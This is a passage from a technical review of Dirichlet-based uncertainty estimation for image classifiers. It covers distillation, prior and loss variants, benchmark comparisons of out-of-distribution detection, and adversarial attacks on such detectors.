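A second approach uses the disagreement between networks as the missing information. Researchers first train M ordinary classifiers, each of which gives a list of class probabilities for every training input. They then train one Dirichlet-based classifier to assign high density to all M lists, which is called distillation. If p_ij is the list from classifier j for input i, the loss is

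−Σ_i Σ_j log Dir(p_ij; α(x_i))

Setting its derivatives to zero gives a condition for every class c:

ψ(S) − ψ(α_c) = average of −log p_c over the M classifiers

The left side is the UCE loss that the Dirichlet would have if c were the correct class. UCE training pushes this loss towards zero for the labelled class only. Distillation instead sets a target for it for each of the C classes. Together, these targets determine the total evidence, which is finite unless the classifiers agree exactly.

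Suppose there are two classes, and half the classifiers assign the first class a probability of 0.45 while the other half assign it 0.55. The best fit is about Dir(50, 50). If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the best fit is about Dir(0.65, 0.65). The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but the strength falls from 100 to 1.3. A single label cannot contain this difference, which is why the argument of Bengs and colleagues about losses that compare a distribution with one label does not apply to distillation.

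However, the sum runs over training inputs. The classifiers might disagree strongly about an unfamiliar photograph, but the distilled network is not trained on their predictions for it. The network can learn which visual patterns accompany disagreement and may recognise them in other images, but the objective does not directly set evidence on OOD inputs. Distilling on additional unlabelled images would provide a target for each one without requiring anyone to identify which are OOD.

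The classifiers can come from several sources. Ensemble Distribution Distillation (EnD²) uses networks that differ in their random starting weights and in the order of their training examples. S2D uses one network and switches off random units to produce different predictions. Shen and colleagues' Bootstrap-Distill trains each of 100 networks on a random 80% of the data.

For each training image, about 20 of these 100 networks have not trained on it, so their predictions show how well the rest of the data determines its label. In EnD², every network has trained on every image and may have memorised its label, so the networks can agree on a training image even if they would disagree on a similar new one.

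The subsets make the Dirichlet depend on the amount of data. Shen and colleagues found that Bootstrap-Distill's mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike that of the other evidential models. The spread still depends on subset size. For a fair coin tossed 100 times, the frequency of heads in random subsets of 80 tosses has a standard deviation of about 0.025. The reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, which uses fresh sets of 100 tosses, has a standard deviation of 0.05. The subsets overlap so much that they understate the uncertainty by half in this example, although a constant factor would not affect the ranking of inputs.

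### The CIFAR comparison

Shen and colleagues used the same base network for every method. The baselines for entropy-regularised UCE are Belief Matching and the two density-based models. The table gives AUROCs in percent for models trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
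| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Posterior Network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Standard evidential model | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| S2D | 89.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| EnD² | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Bootstrap-Distill | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

Bootstrap-Distill averages 94.9% and Belief Matching 94.3%. Belief Matching is slightly better on house numbers and corrupted images, and Bootstrap-Distill is better on the other two sets. On CIFAR-10, training 100 extra networks therefore improves the average by only 0.6 percentage points over a single network trained on an objective equivalent to entropy-regularised UCE.

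Distillation has a much larger effect on CIFAR-100. The next table averages the AUROCs for house numbers, clothing and TinyImageNet.

| Method | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| Belief Matching | 72.5 | 71.0 |
| Posterior Network | 70.4 | 75.4 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| Standard evidential model | 72.4 | 72.0 |
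| EnD² | 78.1 | 83.4 |

With mutual information, EnD² is 5.6 points ahead of the next-best method, and with differential entropy it is 8.0 points ahead. Its results also vary less between runs. On TinyImageNet, its standard deviation with differential entropy is 0.2 points, compared with 6.0 for Belief Matching. Shen and colleagues report a similar advantage for Bootstrap-Distill.

With mutual information, S2D averages 67.8% on the same three sets, worse than Belief Matching. Distillation alone therefore does not help, and the source of the disagreement matters. Switching off units in one network probably gives less varied predictions than training separate networks.

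The comparison does not include the undistilled ensembles, so it does not show how much of their ability to detect OOD inputs the single network keeps. It also does not include a network distilled only from the ensemble's average prediction. Such a network would receive smoother labels but no information about disagreement, and smoother labels might explain part of the gain. On CIFAR-100, EnD² does better with differential entropy than with mutual information. Differential entropy depends more strongly on the mean prediction, which suggests that the mean prediction contributes.

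Once trained, the distilled model needs only one forward pass, but it takes much more computation to train. Each of the 100 networks sees 80% of the data, so with equal numbers of passes over the data, together they need about 80 times the training computation of one network, plus the distillation itself. Shen and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 networks and found that more networks improved detection, especially on CIFAR-100. Distillation also needed a temperature schedule, which starts with softened versions of the classifiers' predictions and gradually sharpens them.

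### Changing the prior

Several recent objectives add no new data or predictions. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) modifies UCE by adding to the expected cross-entropy a KL divergence from the predicted Dirichlet to a prior, with weight 1/τ. The prior has parameters W·a_c, where a_c is the assumed frequency of class c and W is the strength of the prior. The usual flat prior has W = C and equal frequencies.

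The same calculation as for a flat prior gives the optimum Dir(Wa + τη). The total evidence is τ at every ID input for any prior, and the objective still has no term for other inputs. If vacuity is redefined as W/S, it equals W/(W + τ) at ID inputs. With ten classes and τ = 10, lowering W from 10 to 2 reduces the vacuity of an ID input from 0.50 to 0.17 without changing its evidence. Liu and colleagues accept that this uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. They describe it as distributional uncertainty and report OOD detection comparable to existing evidential models.

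Their framework is mainly useful for comparing other variants. One variant, R-EDL, also treats the prior strength as adjustable but changes the squared-error loss. Chen and colleagues set each parameter to e_c + λ, where λ is a prior weight, not the weight of an entropy term. In their example, there are 100 classes and all 100 units of evidence support one class. Adding 1 to each parameter gives that class a probability of only about 0.5, while adding 0.1 gives it 0.91.

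They also apply squared error to the Dirichlet mean, which makes it a plug-in loss, and keep the KL penalty on wrong-class evidence. This removes the variance term, which they say pushes evidence to grow without limit. Even without that term, the loss reaches zero only with unlimited evidence. With ten classes, a certain label and large correct-class evidence, the standard squared error falls as about 108/S², where S is the Dirichlet strength. With λ = 0.1 and no variance term, it falls as about 0.9/S², so adding evidence at a given strength lowers the loss much less.

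The ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the effects of the two changes. It measures detection by AUPR in percent, with strength as the score and ID images as the positive class.

| Version | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential model | 83.6 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| No variance term, λ = 1 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.0 |
| Variance term, λ = 0.1 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| No variance term, λ = 0.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 87.7 |

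Lowering λ to 0.1 or removing the variance term gives most of the improvement on its own. Once λ is 0.1, removing the variance term adds at most one point, which is within the variation between runs. Lowering λ after removing the variance term adds more, with gains of 1.6 points in accuracy and 1.8 points in detecting house numbers. Accuracy rises together with detection, so R-EDL may detect OOD inputs better mainly because it learns the classes better. The AUPR for detecting CIFAR-100 images varies little with λ, staying between 85.9% and 88.1% for values from 0.01 to 1.5.

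A small prior weight has the same side effect as a negative λ_out. With λ = 0.1, an input with no evidence gets a Dirichlet concentrated in the corners of the simplex, so differential entropy is no longer highest where evidence is lowest.

### Raising evidence on neglected training examples

Pandey and colleagues developed generalised regularised models to address training examples that receive almost no gradient because their evidence is close to zero. To demonstrate the problem, they trained an evidential network with ReLU and squared error on four handwritten digits. Two of the digits soon had no evidence, and accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations, whereas a softmax network learned all four.

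Their added term applies when the raw output z_y for the correct class is negative:

−(C/S) · z_y

They treat the vacuity C/S as a fixed weight when computing the gradient, so the gradient is −1 at zero evidence and weakens as evidence grows. They also introduce an activation that equals exp(z) for negative outputs and z + 1 for positive ones. This keeps the exponential's larger gradient at low evidence but stops evidence from growing exponentially. Their analysis covers squared error, UCE and cross-entropy at the Dirichlet mean, and most of the experiments use the last.

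The OOD test used a large pre-trained image network, fine-tuned on one or five examples of each CIFAR-100 class, with images of house numbers as OOD inputs. In the five-example setting with a moderate penalty on wrong-class evidence, the new term raised the AUROC from 63.3% to 88.2%. However, the OOD score was one minus the highest predicted probability, so the result does not show whether vacuity improved.

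The term also raised accuracy in the corresponding classification test, from 49% to 77% with the exponential activation. A classifier that learns its classes makes more decisive predictions on familiar images, and this alone can improve their ranking against unfamiliar ones. The new term can only raise evidence, and it acts only on labelled training examples, so any reduction in evidence on OOD inputs must come indirectly through the features the network learns.

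### Limiting evidence everywhere

The objective in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* modifies squared error. It replaces the penalty on wrong-class evidence with β times the KL divergence of the whole Dirichlet from a flat one, so correct-class evidence now has a cost too. The cosine prototype layer then computes the evidence for class c as

softplus(γ · (cosine similarity − m))

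where the network learns the scale γ and the margin m. Since a cosine never exceeds 1, no input can get more than softplus(γ(1 − m)) units of evidence for a class. This is a real constraint outside the training data. It sets a ceiling, however, and does not require unfamiliar inputs to stay below familiar ones.

The KL penalty can be very strong. For ten classes and a label known with certainty, setting β to 0.5 (the value given for CIFAR-10) puts the minimum of the loss at about 0.35 units of evidence for the correct class. The mean probability of that class is then only 13%, and the vacuity is 0.97. The classifier would still choose the right class, and OOD inputs could still receive less evidence than ID inputs, but even clear ID inputs would have almost maximal vacuity.

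The ablation on CIFAR-10 shows how much each part contributes. The detection figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Version | Accuracy | House numbers | Flowers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error alone | 66.9 | 33.3 | 65.1 | 61.8 |
| With the KL penalty | 73.9 | 82.5 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| With the cosine layer | 80.3 | 81.5 | 78.2 | 78.8 |
| With both | 92.3 | 93.6 | 87.9 | 87.6 |

A model trained with squared error alone ranks most house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. Each addition corrects this, and the combination works best. But the wider penalty is not clearly better than the one it replaces. The standard evidential model, which penalises only wrong-class evidence, scored 80.4%, 82.2% and 82.6% on the three OOD sets. Switching it to the wider penalty improves only the result on house numbers, unless the cosine layer is also added. Accuracy also rises by 25 points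 from the first row to the last, so better features may account for part of the gain.

The medical images test the ceiling more directly. After training on photographs of blood cells, the standard evidential model had an AUROC of 31.3% on colon tissue, 43.0% on kidney cells and 15.3% on CT scans of organs. All three are below 50%, which means the model usually ranked the unfamiliar images as more familiar than the blood cells, most often for the CT scans. The new model's AUROCs were 72.0%, 76.3% and 77.5%.

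The proposed explanation is that the medical images produce unusually long feature vectors, which a linear evidence layer turns into high evidence. The linear theory predicts this failure for inputs beyond the class means, and cosine similarity ignores vector length. The only direct support is feature values from three example images, one of them from CIFAR-10. The blood-cell image was one of the two with larger values, so the comparison does not show that OOD images have longer feature vectors than ID images.

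## Comparative benchmarks and attacks

Most of the experiments so far compare Dirichlet-based classifiers with one another. The practical value of these classifiers also depends on how they compare with other detectors, such as those based on the entropy of an ordinary classifier's prediction, disagreement within an ensemble, or distance in feature space. Many benchmarks include an evidential model, but it is often trained with a squared-error loss, so the results provide little evidence about UCE.

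### Unfamiliar objects on the road

*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as the graph studies, did use UCE. It tests networks that turn pictures from six cameras around a car into a 200-by-200-pixel map seen from above, with each pixel labeled as vehicle or background.

The data come from real drives in nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and Lyft (Palo Alto), and from the driving simulator CARLA. The OOD pixels belong to motorcycles in the real data and deer in CARLA, neither of which appears in any training frame. The three networks use different methods to turn camera images into a map. Lift-Splat-Shoot (LSS) estimates the depth of each camera pixel and projects its features onto the ground. Cross-View Transformer (CVT) learns which parts of the images matter for each map position. Simple-BEV looks up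 image features for points in a three-dimensional grid.

The evidential network is trained on entropy-regularised UCE with λ = 0.001. Ignoring class weights, this sets a target of 1,000 units of evidence at every ID pixel. One formula in the paper equates the Dirichlet's entropy with its KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet, but the two have opposite signs, and only the entropy fits the stated aim of smoother predictions. The table compares the evidential network with ordinary classifiers and ensembles of three, all trained on cross-entropy. The last column uses the paper's new loss, Uncertainty-Focal-Cross-Entropy (UFCE). Figures are AUROCs in percent.

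| Data and network | Softmax entropy | Energy | Ensemble | Evidential, UCE | Evidential, UFCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, LSS | 58.4 | 60.2 | 38.5 | 71.7 | 51.8 |
| nuScenes, CVT | 72.8 | 72.0 | 47.8 | 66.1 | 68.3 |
| nuScenes, Simple-BEV | 68.4 | 63.8 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Lyft, LSS | 55.5 | 59.4 | 40.5 | 44.7 | 48.5 |
| Lyft, CVT | 79.5 | 78.9 | 39.9 | 71.7 | 66.5 |
| CARLA, LSS | 69.3 | 68.3 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 53.5 |
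| CARLA, CVT | 81.3 | 81.3 | 50.5 | 68.5 | 74.8 |

The UCE model beats softmax entropy in only one of the seven settings and averages 64% against softmax entropy's 69%. Similarly, a UCE-trained probe ranked slightly below softmax entropy in the graph benchmark. The ensembles average 46%, which is worse than chance, but this may be due to the score used, which is the variance of the predicted class's probability across only three networks. Yu and colleagues did not report how well the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction detects OOD pixels.

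### The focal loss

Yu and colleagues trace the overconfidence of UCE to its equivalence with Prior Networks when ν = 1. Rearranging this equivalence shows that UCE equals, up to a constant, a KL divergence plus the entropy of the prediction, so minimising UCE also pushes the entropy down.

Their remedy borrows from the focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p_y)^γ so that examples the classifier already gets right count for less. UFCE is the average of this loss over the predicted Dirichlet. For γ = 1 it simplifies to

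(1 − α_y/S) · (ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α_y))

and γ = 0 gives back UCE. The table shows both losses for two classes.

| Output (class 1 correct) | UCE | UFCE, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Dir(11, 1) | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| Dir(101, 1) | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
| Dir(1, 11) | 3.02 | 2.84 |

UFCE penalizes confident mistakes almost as much as UCE does, and confident correct predictions far less. But like UCE, it sets no finite target for evidence and has no term for OOD pixels.

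Yu and colleagues argue that UFCE makes the model less confident because the loss is never smaller than UCE minus γ times the average entropy of the class probabilities. However, minimising a loss does not necessarily minimise a lower bound on it. At Dir(11, 1), the bound is −0.16, which is uninformative because the loss is always positive. Even a tight bound would not show that UFCE limits total evidence, because the entropy in the bound measures aleatoric uncertainty.

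In the benchmark, UFCE beats UCE at detecting OOD pixels in three of the seven settings, but its average score is four points lower. UFCE is better at detecting misclassified pixels on nuScenes, where it raises the AUROC from 81.9% to 87.3% with LSS and from 90.0% to 91.8% with CVT. Softmax entropy scores higher still, at 90.9% with LSS and 94.9% with CVT.

### Training on stand-in objects

The full method adds two more terms. The first uses "pseudo-OOD" pixels from objects that stand in for the unknown ones. These objects are bicycles in the real data and bears, horses, cows and elephants in CARLA. The network treats these pixels the way a reverse-KL Prior Network treats its OOD examples.

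The second term multiplies the loss on each ID pixel by 1 + ξ·C/S, where C/S is the pixel's vacuity at the previous training step. With ξ = 64, a pixel with no evidence counts 65 times as much as one with near-zero vacuity. Yu and colleagues added this term because ID pixels next to OOD objects often had low evidence and caused false alarms.

The ablation on nuScenes adds the parts one at a time. The last row shows an ordinary classifier that uses the same pseudo-OOD pixels to train its energy score.

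| Version | LSS: AUROC | LSS: AUPR | CVT: AUROC | CVT: AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.7 | 0.08 | 66.1 | 0.05 |
| UCE, pseudo-OOD | 88.9 | 31.5 | 92.1 | 21.2 |
| UCE, pseudo-OOD, vacuity weighting | 84.2 | 34.0 | 93.1 | 21.0 |
| UFCE, pseudo-OOD, vacuity weighting | 92.9 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 26.9 |
| Energy, pseudo-OOD | 77.4 | 4.7 | 83.9 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the pseudo-OOD pixels. Models that train on bicycles can also use the frames that contain them, which gives them 24% more frames on nuScenes, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. With the same pixels, the evidential network detects motorcycles much better than the energy detector does, so the Dirichlet objective appears to make good use of them.

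The effect of switching to UFCE is less clear. With LSS, AUROC rises by 8.7 points but AUPR falls, while with CVT, AUROC falls by 0.3 points and AUPR rises. Besides the loss formula, the switch changes the learning rate, which Yu and colleagues list as 0.004 for focal losses and 0.001 for cross-entropy losses, and removes the entropy term from the objective. For CVT they chose γ = 0.05, at which a pixel with a correct-class probability of 0.99 still keeps 79% of its loss. Such a small change is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two CVT models.

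Even the best model would raise many false alarms. Motorcycles cover about 0.02% of the test pixels in nuScenes, or 8 of the 40,000 pixels on an average map. To detect 95% of the motorcycle pixels, the full method with LSS must also flag 21.9% of in-distribution pixels, or nearly 8,800 per map. With UCE alone, it must flag 79.1%.

Detection also depends on how closely the pseudo-OOD objects used in training resemble the OOD objects in the test set. In CARLA, Yu and colleagues kept the same four training animals but tested on kangaroos instead of deer. The AUROC of the UCE model with pseudo-OOD training fell from 88.9% to 81.8% with LSS and from 97.0% to 91.1% with CVT.

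Bad weather can change the ranking. On nuScenes images with heavy simulated snow, the CVT model trained with UCE and pseudo-OOD pixels dropped from 92.1% to 60.4%, and the full method from 92.8% to 67.6%. An energy detector trained with the focal loss fell only from 86.0% to 79.2%. The full method still had the highest AUPR of the three, at 6.7%.

### Image benchmarks

The paper behind the *probly* library compares over twenty methods on photographs. Its standard evidential model is trained with a squared-error loss and its Posterior Network with entropy-regularised UCE. Both use vacuity as the OOD score.

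In the table, "near" OOD images resemble the training classes more closely than "far" ones. For CIFAR-10, the near set is CIFAR-100, and the far figure averages results on images of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs), the near sets contain similar objects from other classes, and the far sets contain textures and wildlife photographs. The figures are AUROCs in percent, averaged over three runs.

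| Method | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Ensemble of ten, mutual information | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Same ensemble, range of entropies | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Gaussian density of features (DDU) | 89.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| Standard evidential model | 86.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
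| Posterior Network | 83.7 | 88.7 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 25.6 | 22.0 | – | – |

All the Dirichlet-based classifiers do worse than the ordinary classifier. The Natural Posterior Network ranks most OOD images as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images, which agrees with the 20.0% that Shen and colleagues measured in their CIFAR comparison. Two groups have found this reversal, so a one-off training failure is unlikely to be the cause.

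The Posterior Network comes close to the standard evidential model on CIFAR-10 but is barely above chance on ImageNet. Density estimation can work on ImageNet, since Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) also computes a feature density and reaches 79.8% on the far sets. DDU fits Gaussians to the features of an already trained classifier, whereas the Posterior Network learns its features and densities together and compresses each image into 16 numbers. Sixteen numbers may be too few to separate 1,000 classes from each other and from all unfamiliar objects. The benchmark doesn't include a network that outputs evidence directly and trains on UCE, so its results can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of this compression.

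The same paper tests active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which examples to have labelled. On handwritten letters in 26 classes, the standard evidential model averaged 17.7% accuracy over the labelling rounds, while an ordinary classifier trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 93.4%. The evidential model probably failed to learn the classes, since poor choices of examples alone could hardly cause such a gap. This may be because examples with almost no evidence produce almost no gradient.

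### Feature clusters and distance

A detector can directly measure how far an image's features lie from each cluster of training features. The Mahalanobis distance scales this measurement by the spread of the training features, so the same gap counts for more in directions where they vary little. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared distance-based detectors with an evidential model on CIFAR-10. The paper describes the evidential loss as a negative log-likelihood with a KL penalty, which suggests cross-entropy at the Dirichlet mean rather than UCE.

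The table gives accuracy and AUROC in percent. The CIFAR-100 test set contains 50 classes with no close match in CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour and plain Mahalanobis detectors use features from the ordinary classifier.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, highest probability | 87.1 | 85.9 | 82.7 | 91.4 |
| Ensemble of five | 95.3 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.3 |
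| Nearest neighbours | 87.1 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 99.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.1 | 60.7 | 57.5 | 85.6 |
| Evidential model, vacuity | 82.0 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 93.7 |
| Ray's detector | 93.1 | 93.7 | 90.8 | 100.0 |

Ray's detector combines features from an early and a late layer, scales them to unit length and computes the Mahalanobis distance. A small network then combines this distance with two other scores into a final score. That network is trained on house numbers and random noise, so only CIFAR-100 tests a kind of OOD image absent from its training data. On CIFAR-100, the detector beats the ensemble by 3 points and the evidential model by 11.

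Much of the second gap may reflect training quality. A ResNet-18, the network used here, normally exceeds 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and every method in the table with higher accuracy also does better on CIFAR-100. Ray stopped training after ten epochs without an improvement in validation loss, which may have ended some runs too early.

Ray's main claim is that tight clusters harm detection. This matters for Posterior Networks because their encoder can lower the UCE loss by shrinking its clusters. Ray tested the claim with CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between each feature vector and its class mean. Removing the penalty raised the average AUROC from 93.7% to 94.8% in a single run. But over five runs with the penalty, the average ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

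The house numbers used to train the final score also mattered less than the text suggests. Ray writes that leaving them out reduced the AUROC on house numbers from 91.6% to 89.1%, but in the results table it rose to 92.2%. The 89.1% figure is for CIFAR-100.

### Reading a ranking

Leaderboards compare complete systems, and results for nominally the same system vary widely. This is true of both the Posterior Network and the standard evidential model. When the standard evidential model is trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on house numbers is 75.2% in the study by Carlotti and colleagues, 84.3% in Ray's, and 96.2% in that of Shen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues scored images by mutual information instead of vacuity, and Ray apparently used a different loss. Even so, the 21-point range is larger than most of the gaps between methods within any one paper.

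Changing the uncertainty score can change a ranking without retraining. In the *probly* results, the two ensemble rows use the same ten networks. The first row uses the ensemble's usual score, which measures how far the networks' predictions diverge from their average. The second takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class, and measures how much the entropy could vary within those limits. Switching from the first score to the second adds 2.4 points on the far sets for CIFAR-10, more than the 1.6 points that the ensemble with the first score gains over an ordinary classifier.

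A poor choice of score can lower the AUROC much more. With dropout, replacing the entropy-based measure with one based on the most likely class reduces the AUROC on house numbers from 89.8% to 63.3%. The second measure is zero whenever all the passes agree on the class, which they usually do for OOD images too.

Tuning is harder to assess from the published results. Yu and colleagues list two runs of their method with the same network, data and settings (λ = 0.01, ξ = 64 and γ = 0.5), but one has an AUPR of 16.5% and the other 31.5%. Either the runs differ in a setting the paper does not list, or repeated training gives very different results, although the paper reports that results vary by no more than 3% between random starts. Either way, the 5.9-point AUPR gain from UFCE with CVT is too small to attribute confidently to the loss.

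Which model ranks best can also depend on the metric. In one series of runs with LSS, raising γ from 0.05 to 1.5 lowered AUROC from 87.6% to 63.4% but raised AUPR from 18.4% to 33.4%. AUPR depends mostly on the pixels with the highest uncertainty, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking. The larger γ therefore put more motorcycle pixels at the very top of the uncertainty ranking but pushed many others far down it.

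The choice of OOD set matters in the same way. Ray's evidential model does better than the ordinary classifier on random noise but worse on house numbers and CIFAR-100, so testing only on noise would have made the evidential model look like the better choice.

### Deliberate attacks

None of these tests use inputs designed to fool the detector. An attacker can search for a small change to an input that moves its uncertainty score in a chosen direction. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) introduced such "uncertainty attacks" for Dirichlet-based classifiers. They perturb OOD inputs until the model is confident about them, or ID inputs until it is uncertain. Either attack can leave the predicted class unchanged, so a test that checks only accuracy could miss it.

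The two-class Gaussian model from the theory above shows how much damage this can do. With OOD inputs centred midway between the classes and d = 2, its AUROC was 86%. Suppose an attacker can move the features of OOD inputs away from the class boundary and those of ID inputs towards it. If the two distances add up to ε standard deviations, the AUROC becomes

Φ((d − ε)/√2)² + Φ((−d − ε)/√2)²

Moving only the OOD inputs by one standard deviation reduces it to 58%. Moving the ID inputs by one standard deviation as well reduces it to 25%, so the detector ranks most pairs in the wrong order. This calculation, which is not from Kopetzki and colleagues, concerns shifts in feature space. The smallest pixel change that can produce these shifts depends on the rest of the network.

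Evidence from feature density is also vulnerable to attack. In the earlier one-feature example, moving an input from 6 to 4 lowers its vacuity from 0.97 to 0.07.

Kopetzki and colleagues found that Dirichlet-based classifiers with standard training were not robust on three uncertainty-estimation tasks. They were also the first to study certifiable robustness for these models. A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a given size can change a particular result, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search method did not find such a perturbation.

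They then tried to make the models more robust by training them on inputs perturbed by attacks on the predicted label, uncertainty attacks or random noise, and measured the effects on both ID and OOD data. Both matter because training on perturbed ID inputs can keep the evidence for those inputs stable without setting any target for OOD inputs. An attacker may then still find an input with high evidence near an OOD input.
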